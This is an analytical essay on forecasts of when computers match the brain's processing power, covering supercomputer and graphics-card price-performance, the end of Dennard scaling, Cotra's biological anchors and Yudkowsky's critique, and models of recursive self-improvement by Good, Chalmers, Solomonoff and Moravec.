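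Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, passed 10¹⁸ in 2022 with a score of 1.10 × 10¹⁸. It may not have been the first to do so, since insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) reported that China, by many accounts, already had two machines of that class, which it had not submitted for ranking. On a test that mixes 64-bit numbers with shorter, less precise ones, Frontier reached 6.86 × 10¹⁸, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022).

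TOP500 (2026) announced that the fastest machine on its November 2026 list was LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The top speed has doubled only once in the four years since Frontier's debut. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reported that the combined speed of all 500 machines rose only 4.4% in six months, to 1.96 × 10¹⁹. At that pace, it would take eight years to double.

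But the list no longer includes the largest computers. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) described how companies building data centres for AI have been buying up the chips and memory. It cited figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, showing that the two biggest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the computing power of 2.1 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so each site has about 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Bostrom's higher estimate for a brain. Bostrom expected AI laboratories to get their hardware later than other scientists. That was true for a while, but now they get it earlier.

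### What $1,000 buys

A graphics card is about the cheapest source of arithmetic for a private buyer, because its chip does thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 in 2020 at $699, according to Hexus' *GA102 as GeForce RTX 3080*. By Nvidia's specifications, the card has 8,704 arithmetic units running at 1.71 billion cycles per second. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the card's maximum speed is 2.98 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

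That rate is for 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. The card is 64 times slower on 64-bit numbers, because Nvidia included only enough 64-bit circuits to make sure that programs needing them would run. It is faster on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because it has separate circuits, called tensor cores, that multiply whole tables of short numbers. A 16-bit number has about three significant digits, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values.

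The RTX 5080 followed in January 2025 at $999, according to The FPS Review. The next table gives each card's processing rates per $1,000. The rates come from NVIDIA (2020) and NVIDIA (2025), except for the newer card's 64-bit rate, which comes from TechPowerUp.

| Precision | 2020: operations per second for $1,000 | 2025: operations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 8.8 × 10¹¹ |
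| 32-bit | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| 16-bit | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8-bit | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4-bit | 6.8 × 10¹⁴ | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |

These are peak rates at launch prices, so they slightly overstate the computing power a buyer gets for the money. Real programs rarely reach the peak, the buyer still needs the rest of a computer, and with memory scarce in late 2026, the card may now cost more than it did at launch. However, Nvidia advertises twice the tensor-core rates for models in which half the stored numbers are zero and the chip can skip them.

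Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 was wrong at every precision. The hardware fell short of 2 × 10¹⁶ by a factor of 30,000 at 64 bits, 470 at 32 bits, 120 at 16 bits and 29 at 4 bits. Counting the skipped operations on zeros would only halve the last figure. Whether Moravec's forecast of 10¹⁴ in the 2020s came true depends on the precision. At 16 bits it came true in 2020, the first year it could have. In 2025, $1,000 bought a little over half of the forecast amount at 32 bits, with a few years left to reach the rest, and less than a hundredth at 64 bits. His 1988 forecast was based on a tenth as much computing power, so at 32 bits it came true ten years early.

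16-bit precision seems the fairest choice for comparing computers with a brain. AI models run well on 16-bit numbers, and if Bartol is right that a synapse has about 26 distinguishable strengths, five bits are enough to record its strength. Nobody has shown that thinking needs the 64-bit precision that physicists need when simulating an explosion, where small rounding errors build up over billions of steps.

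Tensor-core speeds are not directly comparable with Moravec's figures, because he counted general-purpose instructions and tensor cores do little except multiply tables of numbers. He made a similar distinction for Deep Blue, which he credited with 3 million MIPS at chess but only about 1,000 MIPS at anything else. He also thought a universal machine might need ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task. Tensor cores are far less specialised than chess chips, since today's AI models consist largely of the multiplications that tensor cores do. For a very different kind of program, the appropriate figure would be the 32-bit one or lower.

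Moravec's forecast was much less accurate for memory. He expected a cheap machine to have 100 terabytes as well as 100 million MIPS. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, so it would take 6,250 of them to hold 100 terabytes. Moravec and Bostrom both relied on the old ratio of one byte for each operation per second, which no longer holds. The RTX 5080 has one byte for every 14,000 operations per second at 16 bits. A disk could hold more of the data but would deliver it far more slowly. How much the shortfall matters depends on how much a brain stores. Byrnes allowed 100 gigabytes for the cortex, which is only about six times the card's memory.

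### Why the doubling time matters more than the brain estimate

Let P be the processing power that a given sum buys today, B the brain's processing power and T the doubling time in years. Machines then reach the brain's level after

T × log₂(B/P) years.

Because B is inside the logarithm, multiplying it by ten adds only log₂ 10, or 3.3, doublings, which take 3.3 years at a doubling time of 12 months and 5 years at 18 months. Bostrom said that a tenfold increase in his own upper estimate would add only three to five years. Moravec's forecasts show it too. He raised his brain estimate tenfold between 1988 and 1998 but still expected the $1,000 machine by 2030, because he had also come to believe that computers were improving faster.

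An error in the doubling time T, by contrast, changes the predicted wait in the same proportion. Moravec wrote that $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. Getting from there to 100 million MIPS takes 26.6 doublings, which would be complete by 2017 if T is 12 months, by 2030 if it is 18 months, and not until 2043 if it is two years. Each extra month in T delays the result by more than two years. All three rates appear in Moravec's own history of computing since the war, so the past could have supported any of these dates.

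In 2022, Epoch AI found that the 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar of graphics chips had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. For chips used in AI, it later reported an improvement of about 30% a year, nearly the same rate. This slower growth is enough to explain Kurzweil's miss. Writing in 2008, he assumed a doubling every year, or twelve by 2020, but at Epoch's rate there were only about five. With the other seven or so doublings, $1,000 would have bought roughly 150 times as much computing in 2020, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 16 bits, slightly more than he predicted.

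If Epoch's rate continues from 2025, $1,000 will buy Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2041 at 16 bits and 2046 at 32 bits. With ten billion people alive, his forecast for 2055 requires 2 × 10²⁶ operations per second, which is about 40 doublings from the RTX 5080 at 16 bits. At Epoch's rate, hardware would reach that level in the 2120s. To reach it by 2055, performance per dollar would have to double every nine months.

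Even that rate may be too high for recent years. The RTX 5080 came out more than four years after the RTX 3080 but offers only a third more arithmetic per dollar at every precision in the table. Inflation explains some of the weakness, but the gain is still well under one doubling after adjusting for it. These are only two cards from one manufacturer, though, and Nvidia can set high prices when demand is strong.

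Slow growth also makes the uncertainty in the brain estimate matter again. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s spans 13.3 doublings. If processing power doubles every year, computers take about 13 years to get from the low end to the high end, a difference a forecaster could reasonably ignore. If it doubles every 2.5 years, they take about 33 years.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

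Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that its causes will continue. The trend they usually cite is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, estimated that the number of components on a chip doubled every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom complained that people quote different doubling times for the law and apply it to speed as well as to the number of transistors. His own version is growth in computing power per dollar. Forecasts of brain-level hardware depend on this version, but it goes well beyond what Moore observed. Higher transistor counts lead to cheap processing power only if the smaller transistors also run fast without overheating and cost less to make.

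For thirty years, chips ran faster without overheating. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If engineers shrink every length on the chip by 30%, each transistor takes up half the area. Its capacitance falls by 30%, it can work at a voltage 30% lower, and it can switch about 40% more often. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. The same area can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each running faster, without giving off more heat.

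This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and when that threshold is too low, current leaks through even while the transistor is off. With the voltage fixed, the same 30% shrink multiplies each transistor's power by 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, so the chip produces twice the heat per unit of area. Manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds quickly, so they put more processor cores on each chip instead. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, slower than an ordinary desktop computer of 2005, and the machine's speed comes from its 13.8 million cores.

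By NVIDIA's figures, the main chip of the RTX 5080 has 2.7 times as many transistors per square millimetre as that of the RTX 3080. If Dennard scaling still held, the power per square millimetre would have stayed the same, but it rose from roughly 0.5 watts to 0.95. These values are each card's total power divided by the area of its chip, and they are approximate because the total includes the memory and other parts of the card. Transistors also became only slightly cheaper for the buyer. A dollar bought about 40 million of them in 2020 and about 46 million in 2025, an increase of 13% before rounding.

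Moravec answered people who expected the trend to end by pointing to earlier warnings that had proved wrong. In the mid-1970s, he recalled, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips could not shrink much further. The smallest features were about 3 micrometres across, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. The articles' authors predicted that chips would soon get too hot, their wires would interfere with one another, and stray radiation would erase the smaller memory cells. Engineers solved all these problems, often with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up. When similar warnings appeared in 1996 about features of around 0.1 micrometres, he expected the same to happen. He thought the earlier warnings were wrong because the engineers who wrote them were busy perfecting established methods and barely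 noticed the alternatives.

Moravec was right about the number of transistors. In the mid-1970s a chip held about ten thousand components, and the RTX 5080's main chip has 45.6 billion. That is 22 doublings in about fifty years, or one every 27 months, which is close to the rate Moore predicted in 1975. But Moravec also thought the pace might quicken as components based on quantum interference began to replace ordinary transistors. Commercial processors still use ordinary transistors. Kurzweil likewise expected growth to accelerate. In Scientific American he pointed out that speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. By Epoch's measure, the doubling time has since risen to 2.5 years.

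Moravec's history is good evidence that engineers can keep shrinking transistors after others have declared it impossible, but weaker evidence that shrinking will keep bringing the same benefits. Engineers warned about heat both in the 1970s and in 1996. They were wrong that it would stop chips from improving, but within ten years of the second warning it had ended the rapid rise in clock speeds. Bostrom was more careful. He trusted Moore's law to hold for only another fifteen years, and thought that forecasts beyond then should rest on what is physically feasible.

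### Better chips and bigger budgets

Total processing power is the amount spent multiplied by the processing power each dollar buys, so a fall in one can cancel out a rise in the other. Moravec described a case in which this happened between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s. The computers that AI researchers used fell in price from about $10 million to about $10,000. Chips improved enormously, but the researchers' programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because all the improvement had gone into making the machines cheaper.

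Since then, budgets have mostly risen. Bostrom reported that the US government had ordered a machine of 10¹³ operations per second for 2000 at a cost of $85 million. Frontier, with a theoretical peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁸, cost about $600 million. Speed therefore doubled 17.3 times in 22 years, and higher spending accounts for 2.8 of those doublings. The other 14.5 came from more computing per dollar, which doubled every 18 months, faster than Epoch's rate for graphics chips. Part of that gain came from moving most of the arithmetic from general-purpose processors to chips derived from graphics cards, a change that designers could make only once.

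The latest doubling at the top of the list, by contrast, came from using twice the electricity. Frontier performed 52 billion FLOP/s per watt when it first appeared, according to TOP500's *June 2022* (2022). LineShine is twice as fast as Frontier was then, but it uses 42 megawatts, so it also performs 52 billion FLOP/s per watt. More efficient machines may be possible, since LineShine's designers used Chinese processors and no graphics chips. But the most efficient machine above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the November 2026 list, Germany's JUPITER Booster, reaches only 63 billion per watt.

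Higher spending explains even more of the growth in AI computing power. According to Epoch AI figures reported by ITPro, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, or doubling every nine months. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, spending must be nearly doubling annually, which would account for about 70% of the growth, counted in doublings.

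Bostrom warned that funding for chip development would eventually level off, and so will spending on the chips themselves. If buyers kept their budgets constant, the computing power sold each quarter would take more than two and a half years to double.

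## Whether brain-level processing power brings human-level ability

Premise 3 has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, researchers will write software that matches people soon after they have a computer with the brain's processing power. In the weak form, they need that much power but may take decades longer to write the software. A forecaster who uses the date of such hardware to predict the date of human-level AI is assuming the strong form.

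Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, held the strong form.

### Moravec's evidence

Moravec's best evidence came from his own field, robot vision, which by then had a thirty-year record. He matched each level of processing power with what a program could do in real time.

| MIPS | What a vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did |
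| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The bottom row was partly a forecast. Programs could already find objects in clutter at 10 MIPS, but they took about an hour. A 10,000-MIPS computer would cut that to under four seconds, which matters because a robot can't wait an hour to find a cup. However, researchers had written this software before they had computers that could run it quickly, so the example doesn't show that more processing power leads to the software needed to use it.

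Reading and speech are better examples. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It could recognise several thousand words from any English speaker, and it had learned to detect them from hundreds of hours of recordings. Moravec thought learning took over because a 100-MIPS program has too many parameters for people to adjust by hand. This suggests how the strong form could be true, since a program with enough power can learn what its programmers don't know how to write.

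He also had something close to a natural experiment. During the decades when most AI programs had only about 1 MIPS of computing power, the field by his account made little progress. Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Over forty years, chess programs went from hopeless to world champion as the number of move sequences they could explore rose ten-million-fold. After 1990 the power available to other AI programs rose too, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read, recognise speech and drive across the country. Chess is an imperfect comparison, because its fixed rules and obvious measure of success make it easier to program than most of what people do.

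Deep Blue is weaker evidence than it looks. Moravec rated it at one-thirtieth of a brain by multiplying the 200 million positions it examined each second by the 16,000 or so instructions that an ordinary computer needs for each. That rating reflects Deep Blue's method as much as the demands of chess. Paul Christiano later remarked that a program can play far better than people with much less than an insect's brain. In a rough check, Byrnes estimated that a neural network with under 50 million adjustable numbers can probably do this, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses.

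Another of Moravec's examples has the same problem. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. Five weeks at 50 MIPS is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, which by Moravec's estimate is what a brain does in a second and a half. So a machine can surpass people at a particular task with a tiny fraction of a brain's processing power, and its success is little evidence of how much power general ability needs.

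### Supercomputers passed the estimate and nothing happened

IBM's Blue Gene/L exceeded 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, but no system with human-level ability appeared that year or in the next ten. Moravec expected such ability only when a $1,000 computer reached that speed. Still, if a lack of processing power is what holds the software back, the delay after 2005 needs explaining.

Moravec's argument that nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate a person was reasonable for 2005 but no longer held by 2020. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. Finishing in a month would require an average of about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 400 times Moravec's figure for the brain. GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs but was far from matching a person.

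His estimate of the brain's processing power may have been too low, which would explain some of the delay but probably not all of it. Carlsmith's range goes up to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which supercomputers reached in 2018. The largest AI data centres of 2026 have about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than that.

### Producing a mind and running one

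The remaining explanation is that Blue Gene/L might have been powerful enough to run a mind but not to produce one. Moravec partly anticipated this when he predicted that factories would train robots on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of each robot's own computer, and then copy the results.

A child's upbringing gives a rough measure of how much computation training takes. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's figure for the brain the total is

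10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

At its 2005 speed of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Blue Gene/L would have needed about 113 years to do the 10²⁴ operations of training. If the brain does only 10¹⁴ operations per second, as Moravec thought, the total falls to 10²³ operations, which the machine could have finished in 11 years. On his figures, the computation needed for training explains only about a decade of delay, unless machines learn much less efficiently than children do.

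Relative to the computation used in a year of work, people seem to need far less computation for learning than AI does. Byrnes calculated that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had suggested that for AI the same ratio might be several hundred million. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a year's work is 3 × 10²² FLOP, so training would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP at a ratio of 20 and about 10³¹ FLOP at a ratio of 300 million. Byrnes had no good explanation for the gap. He attributes to Carl Shulman the suggestion that a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans would have died long before that. Byrnes thought this was probably part of the answer but not most of it.

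Developers have already trained models with far more computation than a brain performs during an upbringing. Epoch AI estimates that training Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. Its estimates for two later models are about 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, or 20 upbringings, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, or 500 upbringings. Neither of these later models can do everything an adult can, so 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough with the methods that developers use.

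### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough attempt to estimate how much processing power would be enough in 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs slightly from human-level ability, since a model could transform the economy without matching people at everything. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux".

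She compared training with several biological quantities, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's summary, and the last column compares the medians with Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

| Anchor | Median training compute, with 2020 methods | Weight | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | 20 |
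| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² FLOP | 15% | 200,000 |
| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% | 2 million |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | 60 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% | 20 billion |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | 200 trillion |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra's median estimate for a lifetime is 10,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP given by simple multiplication. She raised it partly because engineered products are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied a good chance that a model on the scale of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, would already be transformative, which it plainly wasn't.

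The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, with an average processing power equal to a nematode worm's. The anchor treats evolution as a search that eventually found the human brain, and assumes that developers would have to repeat the whole search.

The neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They suppose a model that does as much computation as a brain for each second of experience, and that has as many adjustable numbers as a neural network of that size normally has. Researchers know roughly how the number of training examples grows with the size of a network. What they don't know is how long each example has to be, which Cotra called the horizon. To learn whether it has chosen the right next word, a model needs a moment. To learn whether it has run a company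 well, it may need years. Her horizons ran from one second to a billion seconds, and this range alone moves the median from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP. (For the genome anchor, the model has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, but a long horizon.)

Cotra combined these requirements with forecasts of budgets, chip prices and better methods, and got a median date of about 2050 and about an 8% chance before 2030.

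### Whether biology tells forecasters anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. He wrote it as an invented dialogue with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy. (His Moravec predicts strong AI by about 2010, which is the real Moravec's date for a supercomputer with enough power and not for a humanlike machine.)

Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. People see that this is absurd because they know brains and chips use energy very differently. He thought brains and AI systems would use computation just as differently, and that forecasters miss this only because they understand neither use well. For example, a neuron rarely fires more than 200 times a second, so the brain can do at most about 100 sequential steps in the time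 it takes to recognise something. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, and may need far fewer operations in total for the same task.

On his account, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much power a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot. Because knowledge accumulates, any estimate of the power needed that is based on today's methods is likely to be too high.

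Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered that Cotra had set a soft upper limit and not tried to name a date. He reasoned that by the time a developer can afford the brute-force method, somebody will probably have used either that method or a cheaper one. Cotra's own text partly supports him, because she makes this argument explicitly. But she then allowed for opposing considerations and treated her median as a rough central estimate, which Yudkowsky was attacking.

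The upper limit holds only if the brute-force method works, and Yudkowsky made a testable guess about that. He mostly suspected that a model with exactly GPT's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. The exact guess remains untested, because nobody has trained a model on the scale of a brain in Cotra's sense and developers have changed the design. But two observations by Alexander favour Karnofsky's view. The regular relationship between computation and performance has mostly held up to 2026, and no new approach has replaced the one Cotra assumed.

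I find Yudkowsky's objection stronger against the numbers than against the method.

 

Cotra's forecast has been wrong mainly about the growth of knowledge, which had been called the hard thing to plot. The quantities she took from biology have mattered less.

### How quickly better methods reduce the computation

Cotra allowed for better methods by assuming that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, though she said she had spent less time on this than on any other part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They also cited optimisation software whose time to solve a standard set of problems had halved every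 13 months. Christiano thought an earlier study of six fields by Katja Grace was consistent with halving times anywhere from 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a slower rate than most of these because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow task with a clear score.

The rate was faster for the most advanced AI models. Alexander reports a comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data from 2020 to 2025 and found that methods became 3 times as efficient each year, against the 1.3 times that Cotra had assumed. Tripling every year means halving the computation required about every seven and a half months. Alexander attributes the difference to the choice of task. He says researchers have already made most of the possible gains on easy tasks, such as matching a 2012 image classifier, and measured rates can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

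A fixed threshold means little when the rate is this uncertain. If a result takes C₀ operations with 2020 methods and efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it takes

C₀ / gᵗ operations.

The lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP falls by 2025 to 2.7 × 10²⁷ if g is 1.3, and to 4 × 10²⁵ if g is 3. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a fifth of the higher figure and 12 times the lower one, so whether developers have passed this anchor depends on g. Even if g is 3, the short-horizon anchor is about 800 times Grok 4's total.

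The forecast date varies just as much. Crox found that computation and efficiency together grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. Going from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor takes 21 years at her rate and 11 at his, which means 2041 or 2031. Her own median was later because she expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model, it gave a date of 2030 for human-level AI. This is also a forecast, so it can't confirm the anchors.

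An average rate of improvement also does not show the jumps that can occur when a new method makes possible something the old one could not do with any affordable amount of computation. Yudkowsky found it unbelievable that, as Cotra's assumptions imply, someone with only the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go using 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players a decade later.

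### What the models of late 2026 can do

The strongest models now write, translate, program and answer questions across more subjects than any one person knows. METR, which tests AI systems, rates each model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a length of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. But an employee who failed half of such tasks would not keep the job, and many human projects take months. In 2026, Alexander still treated human-level AI as something in the future.

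Machines have not gained abilities in the order Moravec expected. He compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Yet by 2023 GPT-4 could hold a conversation on almost any subject, while no robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Lack of processing power doesn't explain the robots' failure, since a $699 graphics card had exceeded his estimate for the brain in 2020. Under the test Moravec proposed in 2008, a skill that robots still lack with that much power counts against the strong form of the claim.

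The strong form is better supported if it refers to training compute. Epoch AI notes that researchers proposed many of the methods behind today's AI decades ago, but that these became competitive only once people had enough computation to train with them. Moravec described something similar for reading and speech. But the methods also improved. On Crox's figures, better methods account for nearly half of the growth since 2020, counted in doublings, so a developer with 2020 methods and today's data centres would be several years behind.

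The weak form fits the evidence better if it is about training, since nobody has produced a model with broad abilities without a very large amount of training compute. This doesn't show whether running a mind takes as much processing power as a brain has, so Byrnes's bet on a gaming PC remains open.

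## The argument that machines would design ever better machines

A machine that can do its designers' work can help design its successor, which can then help design the next one. This recursive improvement is premise 5. It need not lead to an intelligence explosion, in which the pace of improvement keeps rising because each machine speeds up the work on the next. Each improvement might be smaller than the last, until progress falls back to its old pace. Or machines might speed up the work by a fixed multiple. If people alone would double some measure of ability every two years, and machines made the work ten times as fast, the measure would double every 2.4 months, but the pace would not rise further.

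Speeding up progress by a fixed multiple could still be dangerous. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a tenfold speed-up fits a decade of progress into every year, even though the shape of the curve stays the same.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, distinguishes fast progress from the start of an explosion with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number is the boost that a gain in ability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above 1, the effect of the gain grows from one round of development to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. In his model, extra computers or researchers speed up progress without changing this number, so a steep rise in test scores doesn't show that an explosion has begun.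 Ordinary-looking scores don't rule one out either, because just above the threshold the effect grows too slowly to notice. Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together, by using one another's improvements, when none would cross it alone.

Many systems now improve something about themselves without getting better at improving. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method, and strong self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve. They think no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong form. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed outside standard, such as whether a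 program passes its tests.

### The premises Good left out

Chalmers fills in a step of Good's inference. If people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one better than any of theirs, including itself. The new machine can do the same, and the sequence continues as long as every machine does what it is capable of.

The idea that machines might make better machines, but only above some threshold, is older than Good's paper. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann noticed that machines normally make things simpler than themselves, while living things evolve into more complex ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, he concluded that machines below a critical size make things simpler than themselves, but that above that size the process can become "explosive". He had no exact definition of complexity. Good was also vague about how the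 process would work. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

One difficulty with the inference is that Good's machine surpasses any one person, but it takes a team to design a modern chip. A machine slightly better than the best engineer therefore isn't yet better than the team that designed it, although its owners might outdo that team by running hundreds of copies.

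A larger difficulty is that the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, but none reaches 120.

Chalmers rules out this case with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If the first machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, the second can do the same, so the gains compound instead of shrinking. He thought that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on this objection.

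Even if the thesis is true, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations when each machine is 10% better than the last. At one generation a year, that is 73 years, which few people would call an explosion. The argument therefore also depends on a short time between generations.

Chalmers's argument that AI will go beyond human level also assumes that people will produce the first human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an average person would still have average intelligence, although it might run faster. Software that people have written or trained is a better candidate. Developers have extended today's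 training methods many times by adding computation, but they can't infer from this how far beyond human ability the same methods would go.

### When the designers run on the chips they design

One version of the argument needs no gain in intelligence at all, only in speed. Suppose some programs take 18 months to design computers that are twice as fast, and then move onto the new computers. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5 months. The total time for all the doublings is

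18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years. The eleventh takes about 13 hours and the twenty-first takes 45 seconds.

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky argued that if the first doubling of computing speed took two years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers, who quotes the essay, notes that Yudkowsky later marked it as obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

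The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already worked out a more careful version that includes a budget. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the yearly spending on machines. His two equations are

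dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c.

In the first equation, spending adds machine researchers, and adds more per dollar as computers get cheaper. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set the constant a so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. Cutting the budget to a hundredth of that delays this only to 21.5 years.

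Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 forty years later. Ten thousand such machines, which he took as equal to the human community, would then cost $100 million. If people bought them and kept spending $10 million a year, they would reach what he called the infinity point in about 11 years. He took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold first. He said the weak point in his argument was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling. The fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He saw enough new technologies coming to continue the progress for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond those his only evidence was the past record.

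Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, left out money and modelled only the world's knowledge W and computer speed V. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = eᵂ. People working at a steady pace add knowledge at a steady rate, so speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers instead produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then V = −1/t, where time t is negative and speed becomes infinite as t reaches zero. Moravec remarked that around t = −1 a person might mistake this curve for an exponential.

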